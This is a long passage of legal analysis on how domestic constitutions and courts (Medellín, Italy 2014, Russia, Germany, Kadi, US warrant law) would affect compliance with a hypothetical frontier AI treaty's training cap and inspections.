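That depended on whether the duty to obey the International Court of Justice was self-executing, meaning that it became part of federal law automatically on ratification. If a treaty duty is not self-executing, American courts will not enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, found that this duty was not:

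- The optional protocol gives the Court jurisdiction but does not deal with the effect of its judgments.
- Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the Court's decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act in future, which is different from an instruction to judges.
- The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts enforced the judgments automatically, the president and Congress would lose the choice of whether to comply.
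- Medellín and his supporters could not name a single country whose courts treated the Court's judgments as directly binding.

President Bush's instruction made no difference, because only Congress could turn such a treaty duty into domestic law. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, and thought the test was too rigid. The New York Times reported his warning that it could damage relations with other countries under dozens of treaties.

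American courts have enforced other treaties directly. After the War of Independence, Virginia tried to protect its residents from British creditors, but the peace treaty guaranteed the debts. In *Ware v. Hylton*, the Supreme Court put the treaty above the state's law, according to the Federal Judicial Center. A judge could apply the duty to respect a debt to the two parties in court, whereas a duty to "undertake" something usually needs a government to act first.

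Mexico returned to the International Court of Justice, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while the case was pending. Texas executed him the next month, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case* notes. In 2009 the Court found that the United States had broken the order. Oklahoma's governor, however, had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another prisoner named in *Avena*, within weeks of the *Avena* judgment, and he didn't need a court to make it binding first.

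A tribunal's order to delete an illegally trained model could meet the same problem. If the frontier AI agreement copied the wording of Article 94, an American court would probably refuse to enforce the order against the developer, because no American law would require the deletion, even if the Constitution allowed it. Congress could pass such a law when the United States joined.

### Judges who refused an international ruling

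Italian judges found that their constitution prevented compliance with an international ruling. In February 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from civil claims in Italian courts over its forces' crimes in the Second World War. The following year Italy passed a law requiring its courts to dismiss such claims. A tribunal in Florence was hearing three of them, from Italians whom German forces had deported for forced labour. According to the Constitutional Court of Italy's *Judgment 238/2014* (2014), the tribunal asked whether the immunity rule was compatible with the constitution.

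In October 2014, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the part of the law that made courts decline jurisdiction, as the American Society of International Law reported. *CC Judgment 238/2014*, from Italy's Practice, notes that the judges did not directly question the ruling from The Hague. They accepted that it correctly stated international law, but held that Italy's legal system could not incorporate a rule that left victims of war crimes without a court. The Italian constitution protects inviolable rights and access to a judge. In 2015, some Italian courts ordered Germany to pay damages, according to *On human dignity and State sovereignty*.

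Germany sued again in 2022, when claimants were trying to force the sale of German state property in Rome. Italy then created a fund from its own budget to compensate the victims and barred them from enforcing their judgments against Germany. This arrangement, which the Constitutional Court accepted in 2023, reconciled the constitution with international law.

Russia used a similar argument for a less sympathetic cause. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Russian constitution's ban on voting by convicted prisoners. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up over tax claims. According to *Amendments to the 1993 Constitution of the Russian Federation Concerning International Law*, members of the Russian parliament responded in June 2015 by asking the Constitutional Court to review six laws,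 complaining that these laws required Russia to carry out the European Court's judgments even when they conflicted with the constitution.

The Constitutional Court ruled that Russia could carry out such judgments only if they conformed to its constitution. A December 2015 law then created a procedure for blocking them, according to the Public International Law & Policy Group's *Russia's Constitutional Amendment from an International Law Perspective*. The Court blocked most of the voting judgment in 2016 and the Yukos payment in 2017.

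In 2020 Russia wrote this power into its constitution and extended it beyond the international human rights bodies covered by the earlier law. The amendment applies to decisions of "interstate bodies" in general, as Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, pointed out. That would presumably include an AI tribunal. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected that Russia had accepted the Strasbourg court and could not choose which judgments to carry out, as Agence Europe reported in *Council of Europe experts call for deletion of amendment*.

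The Italian judges ruled against a law their own government had sponsored in order to comply, and did so to protect individuals, while the Russian judges saved their government €1.9 billion. The American Society of International Law also noted that the Russian amendments would let the upper house of parliament dismiss Constitutional Court judges. These differences affect how far other governments should trust a constitutional objection. Article 27 makes no exception for them, probably because an international court would struggle to tell which country's judges were sincere.

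### When a later parliament changes its mind

A constitution can also let a parliament break a treaty that it was free to keep. In a 1985 treaty with Turkey, Germany agreed not to tax income its residents earned from jobs in Turkey. A German law of 2003 then exempted that income only if the taxpayer proved that they had paid the Turkish tax or that Turkey had waived it. A married couple without such proof received a German tax bill for 2004 and challenged it.

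The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) upheld a law that overrode a treaty. In Germany, most treaties rank as ordinary federal statutes, so a later statute can override them. General rules of customary international law rank above statutes but below the constitution. The judges relied mainly on the principle of democracy. Voters give a parliament power for a limited time, so it must not be able to bind the next one. The German parliament also cannot withdraw from a treaty by itself, so if it couldn't legislate against one, a single vote to approve a treaty could bind it permanently.

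The judges did not say this cancelled Germany's promise to Turkey. They read Article 27 as preventing a state from using its own law as an excuse to other countries for breaking a treaty, but as leaving each state to decide which rule its own courts apply. They also listed the other party's remedies, including demanding compliance or reparation and, after a serious breach, ending the treaty.

Justice Doris König dissented, arguing that the majority had let parliament deliberately break treaties without restriction. She wanted parliament first to weigh the purpose and urgency of the new law against the harm to people who relied on the treaty, and to check whether Germany could lawfully leave or change the treaty within a reasonable time. Her approach would suit a cap on AI training, because a parliament would have to try to leave or change the treaty lawfully before it licensed a forbidden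 training run. Under the majority's rule, a new German parliament could allow such a run by ordinary statute. The US Congress could do the same, because American courts also apply a later federal statute over an earlier treaty.

### The European Union's court

The EU's Court of Justice has defended the EU's founding treaties much as national judges defend constitutions. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it suspected of financing terrorism. The EU froze his assets, as the UN Charter required EU member states to do. Nobody told Kadi what the evidence was or gave him a hearing.

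In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as far as it applied to Kadi. It said it was reviewing only the regulation, not the Security Council's decision, and that no international agreement could displace the basic rights in the EU's own legal order. It left his assets frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU gave him a summary of the reasons and listed him again, but he sued again and won in 2013. By then the Security Council had appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings and removed Kadi from its list.

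*Kadi* is the most encouraging of these cases for people who want constitutional courts to resist international decisions. Governments could still freeze terrorist funds after the ruling, and the judges' objections helped make the international procedure fairer. A frontier AI agreement that let a council blacklist a company on secret evidence would invite the same challenge in Europe.

The Court was stricter in Opinion 2/13, issued in December 2014. The EU's founding treaties require it to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and negotiators had drafted an agreement for that purpose. The Court held that the draft was incompatible with those treaties. One of its objections was that member states could have taken disputes about EU law to the European Court of Human Rights, although they had promised to settle such disputes within the EU. Critics thought the judges were protecting their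 own authority. Negotiators did not provisionally agree on most of the changes to the draft until 2023.

The delay's one advantage was that nobody broke a treaty. The Court examined the draft before the EU was bound by it, so the dispute stayed inside the EU. An AI agreement with its own tribunal might well go through the same examination before the EU joined.

### How both views can be right

The *Alabama* arbitrators decided what one state owed another, while the justices in *Reid* decided what American officials could do to an American citizen. In the California example, then, the judge can be right that the inspectors may not enter, and the tribunal can also be right that the United States has broken the agreement.

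The tribunal would not accept the judge's independence from the government as a defence. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's courts counts as conduct of the state, just as its army's does. Palchetti (2017), in *Italian concerns after Sentenza 238/2014*, argues that lawyers cannot understand what happened in Italy if they treat the state as a single actor. The Italian parliament tried to comply, and the judges stopped it. That division would not have given Italy a defence in The Hague.

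A direct conflict is less common than these cases might suggest, because judges try to avoid one. The New York judge in the PLO case found a way to read the new law that kept the United States within its agreement. German courts also presume that parliament meant to respect Germany's treaties unless it clearly said otherwise. Where no such reading is possible, the remedy depends on why the court refused:

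| Reason for the refusal | Example | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The constitution forbids what international law requires | Italy, 2014 | An amendment to the constitution, or a change in the international duty |
| No domestic law carries out the duty | *Medellín*, 2008 | A law to carry it out |
| A later statute contradicts the treaty | Germany, 2015 | Repeal of the statute |

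A government may call all of these constitutional problems, but a majority in parliament could fix the last two. The other parties should therefore ask which provision prevents a government from complying before they accept that it cannot.

### Why an international tribunal leaves the constitution in force

A tribunal that found the United States in breach would have no authority to strike down the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, because the parties would have consented to let it decide only disputes about the agreement. It could find a breach without deciding whether the constitution is valid or whether the judge in California understood it, because Article 27 prevents a state from using its constitution as an excuse.

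The predecessor of the International Court of Justice took this approach in 1926, in a case about German-owned property in Poland. It treated national laws as facts, like a government's other actions. The judges could decide whether Poland broke its treaty by applying a law, but their role was not to interpret the law for Poland. International judges usually accept what a country's highest court says its law means. They need to examine a constitution more closely when a state relies on Article 46 or when the treaty allows for constitutional limits.

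An international court can still find that a constitution violates a treaty. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution violated the European Convention on Human Rights because it reserved the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, which excluded Jews and Roma. Fifteen years later the provision was still in force. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Chile had wrongly banned the film *The Last Temptation of Christ* and ordered it to end prior censorship, which its constitution allowed. Chile, by contrast, amended its constitution within months. In both countries, only the national legislature could change the text.

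### What a state can do after its courts refuse

The duty continues after the refusal, so the government should first look for another way to perform it. If the judge in California kept the inspectors out, the government could ask the company for consent or give the inspectors chip records that it could lawfully demand. Russia eventually found a partial solution like this for prisoners' votes. It created a form of forced labour outside prison in which those serving the sentence can vote, and in 2019 the Council of Europe's governments accepted that as compliance.

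If no other method works, the state owes reparation, and some governments would rather pay than comply. A WTO panel ruled in 2000 that the United States was wrongly letting bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. Congress did not change the law, and the United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years of harm to European rights holders. A missed inspection would be much harder to price, since nobody would know what the inspectors might have found.

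Money may also fail to keep the agreement in force. If refusing an inspection counted as a material breach, a judge's decision to protect one company's premises could end the cap everywhere, even if the American government had tried in good faith to comply.

The parties could instead renegotiate the duty. After Germany gave notice to end its 1985 tax treaty with Turkey, the two countries signed a new one in 2011. Renegotiating is easier between two countries than among fifty, and the country asking for the change will probably have to offer something in return.

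A country that can amend its constitution can remove the obstacle completely. France's constitutional council found in January 1999 that the treaty creating the International Criminal Court conflicted with the constitution, partly because it removed the president's immunity. France amended the constitution that summer and ratified the treaty in 2000. An American amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the United States has not adopted one since 1992.

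A state that can do none of this may withdraw from the treaty. Withdrawal ends its future duties under the treaty, but it remains responsible for earlier breaches. The United States still owed the prisoners in *Avena* a review after it left the optional protocol, and Russia still owed the Yukos shareholders €1.9 billion after it left the European human rights convention in 2022.

Leaving the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would be harder, because a departing state must give up chip clusters, and their owners could go to the same courts to keep them.

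## Treaty clauses that make room for constitutional limits

In the California example, the judge and the tribunal reach opposite results because the agreement promised inspectors more access than American law allows. Some treaty lawyers would prevent this conflict in the drafting. If the agreement had allowed time for a warrant and specified what the United States owed if the judge refused one, she could have applied the Constitution without putting her country in breach.

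A constitutional saving clause makes a treaty duty subject to a party's constitution, or takes the party's constitutional duties into account. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not prevent a state from relying on such a clause, because the clause is part of the treaty and not the state's own law. Saving clauses can bring in states that would otherwise stay out, but they can also leave the other parties less sure of what they will get in return for their own promises.

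### Managed access in the chemical weapons treaty

In 1984 Vice President George Bush took an American draft of a chemical weapons ban to Geneva. According to *Still Rudderless*, by the arms control analyst Amy Smithson, the draft shocked other governments by allowing inspections at any time and place, with no right to refuse. The treaty signed in 1993 kept challenge inspections but gave the inspected state more protection.

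Under paragraph 41 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, an inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, taking into account any constitutional duties it has concerning private property and searches. It may also take measures needed to protect national security, but it may not invoke these provisions to hide a violation. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of addressing the concern that prompted the inspection.

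Inspection under agreed restrictions like these is known as managed access. The inspected state can, for example:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical, or what it breaks down into, is present;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

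The state must then try to show that whatever it kept from the inspectors is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let them look into a room from the doorway. In their report, the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. Other governments therefore learn that the state held something back, even if it had a good legal reason.

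The timetable leaves time for a court hearing, because the state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site. The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

A frontier AI agreement could copy the structure but not all the details. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect trade secrets without hiding any chemicals, but a data centre's computers hold the evidence. Chemical inspectors may check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not the staff or their private cars. Under the same rule, an engineer could carry a trained model out of a data centre in her pocket. The restricted chemical test is a better precedent, because inspectors could in principle run agreed software that showed only whether a training run had exceeded the cap.

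### How the United States carried out the bargain

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 and attached 28 conditions. President Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, promised to implement them. The conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) include the following:

- The treaty does not require or authorise anything that the US Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".
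- If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. For a routine inspection of a declared site, it needs only an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- The president must submit any amendment of the treaty to the Senate.

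The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the council amend the treaty for every party. If the Senate approved a frontier AI agreement like this with the same condition on amendments, the American council member would have to withhold agreement until the Senate consented. A change to the training threshold could then take months.

The chemical treaty bans reservations to its articles, which may be why the Senate called its own terms conditions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) explains that in one condition the Senate claimed the right to make reservations despite the ban, but did not exercise it. The day after the vote, Clinton certified in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the United States had informed the other parties of this claim. The Senate also urged American negotiators never to accept such a ban again.

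Congress enacted the warrant rules in October 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must give the judge the reasons for choosing the site, appropriate evidence from the accusing state, and any other evidence of probable cause. The warrant must name the inspectors and list the areas, documents and computers they may examine. Another section of the U.S. Code requires notice to the owner, including appropriate evidence from the accusing state.

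Those rules are reasonable for a search of private property, but they might require a foreign accuser such as China to show an American judge, and perhaps the suspected company, what its intelligence services knew about a data centre. If China refused, the judge might find no probable cause. The United States could then keep the inspectors out without breaking the treaty, but paragraph 42 would require it to look for another way to answer China's concern.

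As the U.S. Congress enacted it, the 1998 law also lets a company claim compensation if inspectors take or disclose its trade secrets. The government may not require anyone to waive a constitutional right related to these inspections in exchange for a federal contract. If an AI law had the same rule, the government could not make developers accept warrantless inspections as a condition of selling models to the Pentagon.

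### The president's power to refuse

The most controversial provision of the 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he determines may threaten national security. He does not have to go to a judge, and the provision does not mention the duty to offer an alternative.

The power to refuse a challenge inspection and the ban on sending samples abroad were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The treaty's supporters believed that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and would weaken it if other countries copied the idea (Congressional Research Service, 2001). They had hoped to get sections added by the Judiciary Committee revised before the bill became law (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

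Smithson had made the same criticism in early 1998, before the law passed, in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. She argued that the power to refuse challenge inspections "directly contradicts" the American promise to accept them anywhere on US territory. She pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had accepted the treaty's inspection rules because managed access already protected their secrets.

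The critics seem to be right about the treaty. Paragraph 41 lets a state protect secrets during an inspection, but the state still has to open the site. The law's defenders could argue that the president should offer an alternative whenever he refuses an inspection, because the law's opening words require him to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. The power to refuse is still in the US Code, but nobody has tested either reading because no state has requested a challenge inspection.

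### Mentioning the constitution in the duty itself

Small differences in wording can decide how much a state has promised. Article V of the 1948 Genocide Convention requires parties to pass the necessary laws "in accordance with their respective Constitutions". The phrase mainly concerns how a parliament legislates. It does not allow a state to leave genocide unpunished, so the other parties give up very little by accepting it.

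The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking requires parties to make it a crime to possess drugs for personal use, but only "subject to [their] constitutional principles and the basic concepts of [their] legal system". A state whose constitution protects personal drug use may therefore have no duty to punish it. In 1994 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down penalties for possessing small amounts, ruling that they violated personal freedom.

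The negotiators did not attach those words to the duty to punish production and sale. When Canada legalised the sale of cannabis in 2018, its government acknowledged that this would breach the drug treaties.

A frontier AI agreement could divide its duties in the same way. The training cap and the duty to declare chips would have no constitutional exception, while a ban on publishing certain research could be subject to each party's constitutional principles. Some research restrictions would then not apply in countries with strong protection for speech, but nobody could cite free speech to justify exceeding the cap.

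### Reservations and objections

If a treaty's wording does not protect a state's constitution, the state can try to protect it with a reservation, a statement made on joining that excludes or changes how a provision applies to it. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988 with a reservation in nearly the same words as its later condition on the chemical treaty. Under the reservation, nothing in the convention requires or authorises action prohibited by the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". One American concern was the duty to punish incitement to genocide, since the Constitution protects much hateful speech.

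Several European governments objected to the reservation. Britain and the Netherlands complained that it left unclear how much the United States had agreed to do, and the Netherlands added that a state cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach. Germany instead read the reservation as a reference to Article V that left American duties under the convention unchanged.

Objecting to another state's reservation often has little effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. If a reservation is permissible and another state objects, the treaty normally still applies between the two, except that the provisions the reservation concerns do not apply, to the extent of the reservation. This is close to what the reserving state wanted. The objecting state can instead refuse to have the treaty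 in force between them, but the other state then owes it nothing under the treaty.

The International Law Commission's 2011 guide on reservations is stricter, allowing a reservation that protects specific domestic rules only if it leaves the essential elements of the treaty intact. The American reservation to the Genocide Convention refers to the whole Constitution, so other governments cannot tell which duties it might affect. A reservation to a frontier AI agreement could be much clearer, stating, for example, that American inspectors will obtain a warrant before entering private premises without consent.

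The United States also made a reservation to the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause, requiring its specific consent before any dispute involving it could go to the International Court of Justice. In 1999 that reservation ended Yugoslavia's case against the United States over the NATO bombing campaign. The two reservations are more powerful together, because if a state interprets its own constitution and cannot be sued, nobody can correct its interpretation. A frontier AI agreement that allowed constitutional reservations should therefore prohibit reservations to the procedure for reviewing them.

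### Security exclusions and federal clauses

Some treaties exclude sensitive subjects from the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard protocol gives its nuclear inspectors wider access than older agreements did. The American version, which took effect in 2009, denies inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to related places and information.

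The exclusion causes little trouble in the nuclear case because the United States may lawfully keep nuclear weapons, and the main nuclear treaty does not require it to accept these inspections. A training cap would bind the United States and other parties equally. If the United States excluded its military data centres from inspection, China could not check the sites it was probably most worried about, and would want the same exclusion for its own military data centres.

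Countries without nuclear weapons accept the standard protocol without this exclusion. If they cannot provide access to certain locations, they must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means without delay. This rule closely resembles paragraph 42 of the chemical treaty's annex, and it suits a cap better than a complete exclusion would.

In a federal state, the national government may lack the power to legislate on subjects that belong to its states or provinces. Article 33 of the Council of Europe's AI convention therefore lets a federal state enter a reservation, accepting duties consistently with its division of powers. The central government remains bound. It must also tell its states or provinces about provisions within their powers, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act, but it does not have to make them comply. The convention permits no other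 reservation, and the parties are supposed to discuss the effects of any reservations made.

A federal clause could create a serious gap in a training cap, because a developer could move to a province that had not adopted the cap. By contrast, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) applies to all parts of federal states without exception. The United States could probably accept the same rule for a training cap, because Congress has broad power over commerce between the states, and operators of large data centres buy chips and sell services across the country.

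The Commission's proposal for joining the AI convention, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), would fit the convention into the EU's legal order by implementing it exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Other parties would know where to find the rules. But if a treaty required more than existing EU law did, the EU would have to change its law first.

### Checking the treaty before ratification

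A government can also ask judges to check whether a treaty conflicts with the constitution before ratifying it. In France, the president, the prime minister, the head of either house of parliament, or 60 members of either house can refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council. If the council finds a conflict, France must amend its constitution before it can ratify the treaty, as it did before joining the International Criminal Court.

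This avoids a later breach but can keep a country out of the treaty. In June 1999 France's Constitutional Council found that the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages conflicted with the constitution. An attempt to amend the constitution failed in the Senate in 2015, and France has not ratified the charter.

Germany has no identical procedure, but its Federal Constitutional Court can examine the law approving a treaty before the president completes ratification. In September 2012 the court allowed Germany to join the eurozone's rescue fund on two main conditions. The government had to ensure that Germany's liability could not exceed €190 billion without German consent, and that secrecy rules would not keep information from parliament. All the member governments issued a declaration confirming both points, and Germany ratified the treaty that month. A similar declaration for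 a frontier AI agreement could confirm that inspectors would apply for warrants.

In 2020, however, the German court annulled the law approving an agreement to create a European patent court, because parliament had passed it without the necessary two-thirds majority. Only a few dozen members had attended the vote. Parliament voted again, and the patent court opened in 2023.

In the EU, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on a planned agreement. If the opinion is negative, the agreement cannot take effect unless the negotiators change it or the EU changes its founding treaties. The Court stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights in this way, but in 2019 it approved the investment tribunal in a trade agreement with Canada. It found that the tribunal would treat EU law as a fact and would not give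 binding interpretations of it. The opinion came about twenty months after Belgium asked for it, which would be a long delay for an AI agreement if companies were still free to train larger models in the meantime.

American federal courts decide only actual disputes, so they do not rule in advance on whether a treaty is constitutional. The Supreme Court's justices took this position in 1793, when they declined to answer George Washington's questions about the country's treaties with France. The Senate and government lawyers can look for conflicts with the Constitution beforehand, but a judge may later disagree with them.

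Early review also covers only the text that exists at the time, so it would offer little protection against duties a council later added by amendment, unless the agreement gave states time to review each amendment before it took effect.

### Whether a state ends up deciding its own duties

Critics of saving clauses argue that they let a party decide its own obligations. The phrase "as interpreted by the United States" is open to this criticism because it gives no one else a say in the interpretation. But even a neutral reference to constitutional duties helps a government whose courts follow its wishes. Paragraph 41 forbids a state from using its constitution to hide a violation, but inspectors may need to enter the building to find out whether it is doing so.

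Defenders reply that the duty to offer an alternative preserves the bargain. The accusing government wants to know what happened, and entering the building is only one way to find out. If a judge kept inspectors out of a laboratory, they might still learn whether it had trained a large model from chip logs, electricity records and interviews with willing employees. The accused government could then respect its constitution but would gain little by citing it to hide a violation.

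The IAEA's dealings with Iran give both sides some support. The agency had long wanted to inspect a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. In September 2015 Iran, rather than the agency, took samples there, under procedures and camera surveillance agreed between them. Critics ridiculed the arrangement, but the samples contained two particles of processed uranium, and the agency did not accept Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals. The agency also reported that Iran's extensive building work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to establish the facts. The substitute inspection produced useful evidence, but other evidence was probably destroyed during the delay before it.

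The reply therefore depends on how quickly the government provides the alternative and how much it reveals. "Every reasonable effort" is also a weak standard, because a government can try hard, fail, and still have complied. When the Senate approved the chemical treaty, it wanted other countries held to a stricter standard, declaring that compliance should be "measured by performance and not by efforts". The chemical inspectors report on the access they received, but the annex does not expressly empower anyone to rule on a constitutional objection.

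A frontier AI agreement could correct both weaknesses by having neutral experts decide whether the alternative was good enough, and by pausing the suspected chips until it was. National judges would still interpret their own constitutions. The chips' owner might challenge the pause in court, so each party would need to pass the necessary law, including provision for any compensation, before joining.

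### An illustrative clause

The following wording is only an illustration and does not come from any existing treaty or draft:

1. A party may limit or refuse an inspection on constitutional grounds only if a court order or a named provision of its constitution prevents access. It must first seek any consent or warrant that would allow the inspection.
2. Within two days of the request, the party must explain the obstacle and offer another way to answer the concern, such as sealed chip records or tests that its own staff carry out while inspectors watch.
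3. Three neutral experts from a standing list, including at least one constitutional lawyer, decide within five days whether the obstacle is genuine and whether the offer is good enough. They must accept what the party's highest court has ruled about its constitution.
4. The party must keep the suspected chips switched off from the time it raises the objection until the experts are satisfied. The experts may end the pause early if the accusation has no credible basis.
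5. If the party has not answered the concern within thirty days, the other parties may treat this as an unexcused refusal of the inspection. No constitutional objection permits training above the cap.

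## Which duties in a frontier AI agreement would meet constitutional objections

Negotiators would need a saving clause for only some duties. Requiring data centres to register their chips would raise few constitutional objections anywhere, but a ban on professors publishing a better training algorithm would probably fail in an American court. The United States matters most because many of the developers that a cap would bind are American, and its judges can stop the government from carrying out a treaty.

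*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat limits on AI. Scher also co-wrote the treaty draft and supervised the legal work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's project notice, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), says the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point. The leading cases concern hotels, raisins and hydrogen bombs, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork.

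### The training cap and the register of chips

A developer might argue that a cap on training violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in a language that other people can read and discuss. They doubt that judges would protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine. The amendment does not cover hardware.

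A cap also limits the number of operations regardless of what the model will output. American courts call such a rule content-neutral and judge it more leniently than a rule aimed at particular ideas. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied this test to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's national security concerns.

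The developer's best precedent is probably a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publication used each year, so it fell on a few large newspapers. A language model needs computation roughly as a newspaper needs ink, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect only a few companies. But Minnesota could offer no good reason for singling out the press, whereas a government could say that it limits large training runs because large models are the dangerous ones. The government would probably win, though no court has ruled on the point. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared to hold that it was at that stage of the case.

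The register of chips is even less open to constitutional objection. When the Supreme Court struck down surprise police checks of hotel guest records in 2015, it left the duty to keep those records in place.

### Inspecting private data centres

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector tried to enter the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), five of eight U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, so the inspector needed a warrant.

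Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency only has to show that it chose the site under reasonable standards, such as a neutral inspection plan, and does not need evidence of a violation. It can also apply without telling the owner, so that the inspection remains a surprise. A US agency could therefore inspect declared data centres on a schedule and obtain a warrant whenever an owner refused.

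That would not cover everything in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Article VII requires continuous checks on how large chip clusters are used, with methods that may include inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. A warrant for one visit cannot authorise a permanent presence. The government's best answer would be an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners have a weaker expectation of privacy, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that took cars apart. Warrantless inspections of such a business are lawful if they meet three conditions:

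- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law makes inspections certain and regular enough to take the place of a warrant.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to extend the exception for closely regulated industries to hotels. They counted only four such industries in 45 years of cases (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and said that hotels, unlike these, are not inherently dangerous. Outside the exception, a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing an inspection. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* (2015) that the Court had apparently narrowed the exception.

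Congress could compare data centres to mines, where the danger justified inspections without a warrant. Opponents could reply that data centres have no tradition of close regulation. In *Burger* the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a fairly recent set of rules because car junkyards were fairly new, but it added that they were a branch of an older trade that New York had regulated for years. Data centres do not obviously belong to an older regulated trade.

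Since *Patel*, lower courts have reached different results on whether particular industries are closely regulated. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California treated massage parlours as closely regulated. In 2024 another appeals court revived a challenge to Kansas's inspections of dog kennels, partly because the industry lacked a long tradition of regulation, according to a summary on animallaw.info. The court also let the owners challenge a rule that made them give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. These rulings matter for AI because Scher and colleagues cite two licensed industries as precedents: nuclear power, with two resident inspectors at each commercial plant, and meat, where slaughter cannot proceed without inspectors present.

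Challenge inspections fit the exception poorly because they are irregular by design. The government should get a warrant for them. *Patel* partly addresses the delay by allowing officers who reasonably suspect tampering to guard the records until a hearing. An AI agency could similarly seal a data centre's logs while a judge considered the company's objections.

### Questioning and tracking researchers

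Under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. A researcher may agree to talk, and *Barlow's* confirms that employees are free to report what they see at work. Compulsory interviews are more open to constitutional objection because, if the banned research is a crime, the Fifth Amendment lets a researcher refuse to give answers that could help convict her.

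Prosecutors can overcome that refusal by promising not to use her answers, or anything they learn from them, against her. But she might also fear prosecution in China. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not normally justify silence. It left open whether that fear could justify silence when countries have passed similar criminal laws and one of them gathers evidence for another to use. A treaty that made every party punish the same research would come close to that situation.

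A version of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. Its Article IX would let the authorities monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment. Scher and colleagues kept only the monitoring of employment. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records, so American judges would be unlikely to allow routine tracking of people suspected of nothing.

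### Banning research and publication

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify each activity as controlled or prohibited. Parties would have to stop people from carrying out, teaching, publishing or funding prohibited research. The version of Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, however remote the danger.

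American courts are most hostile to prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test a ban on publishing AI research would have to pass.

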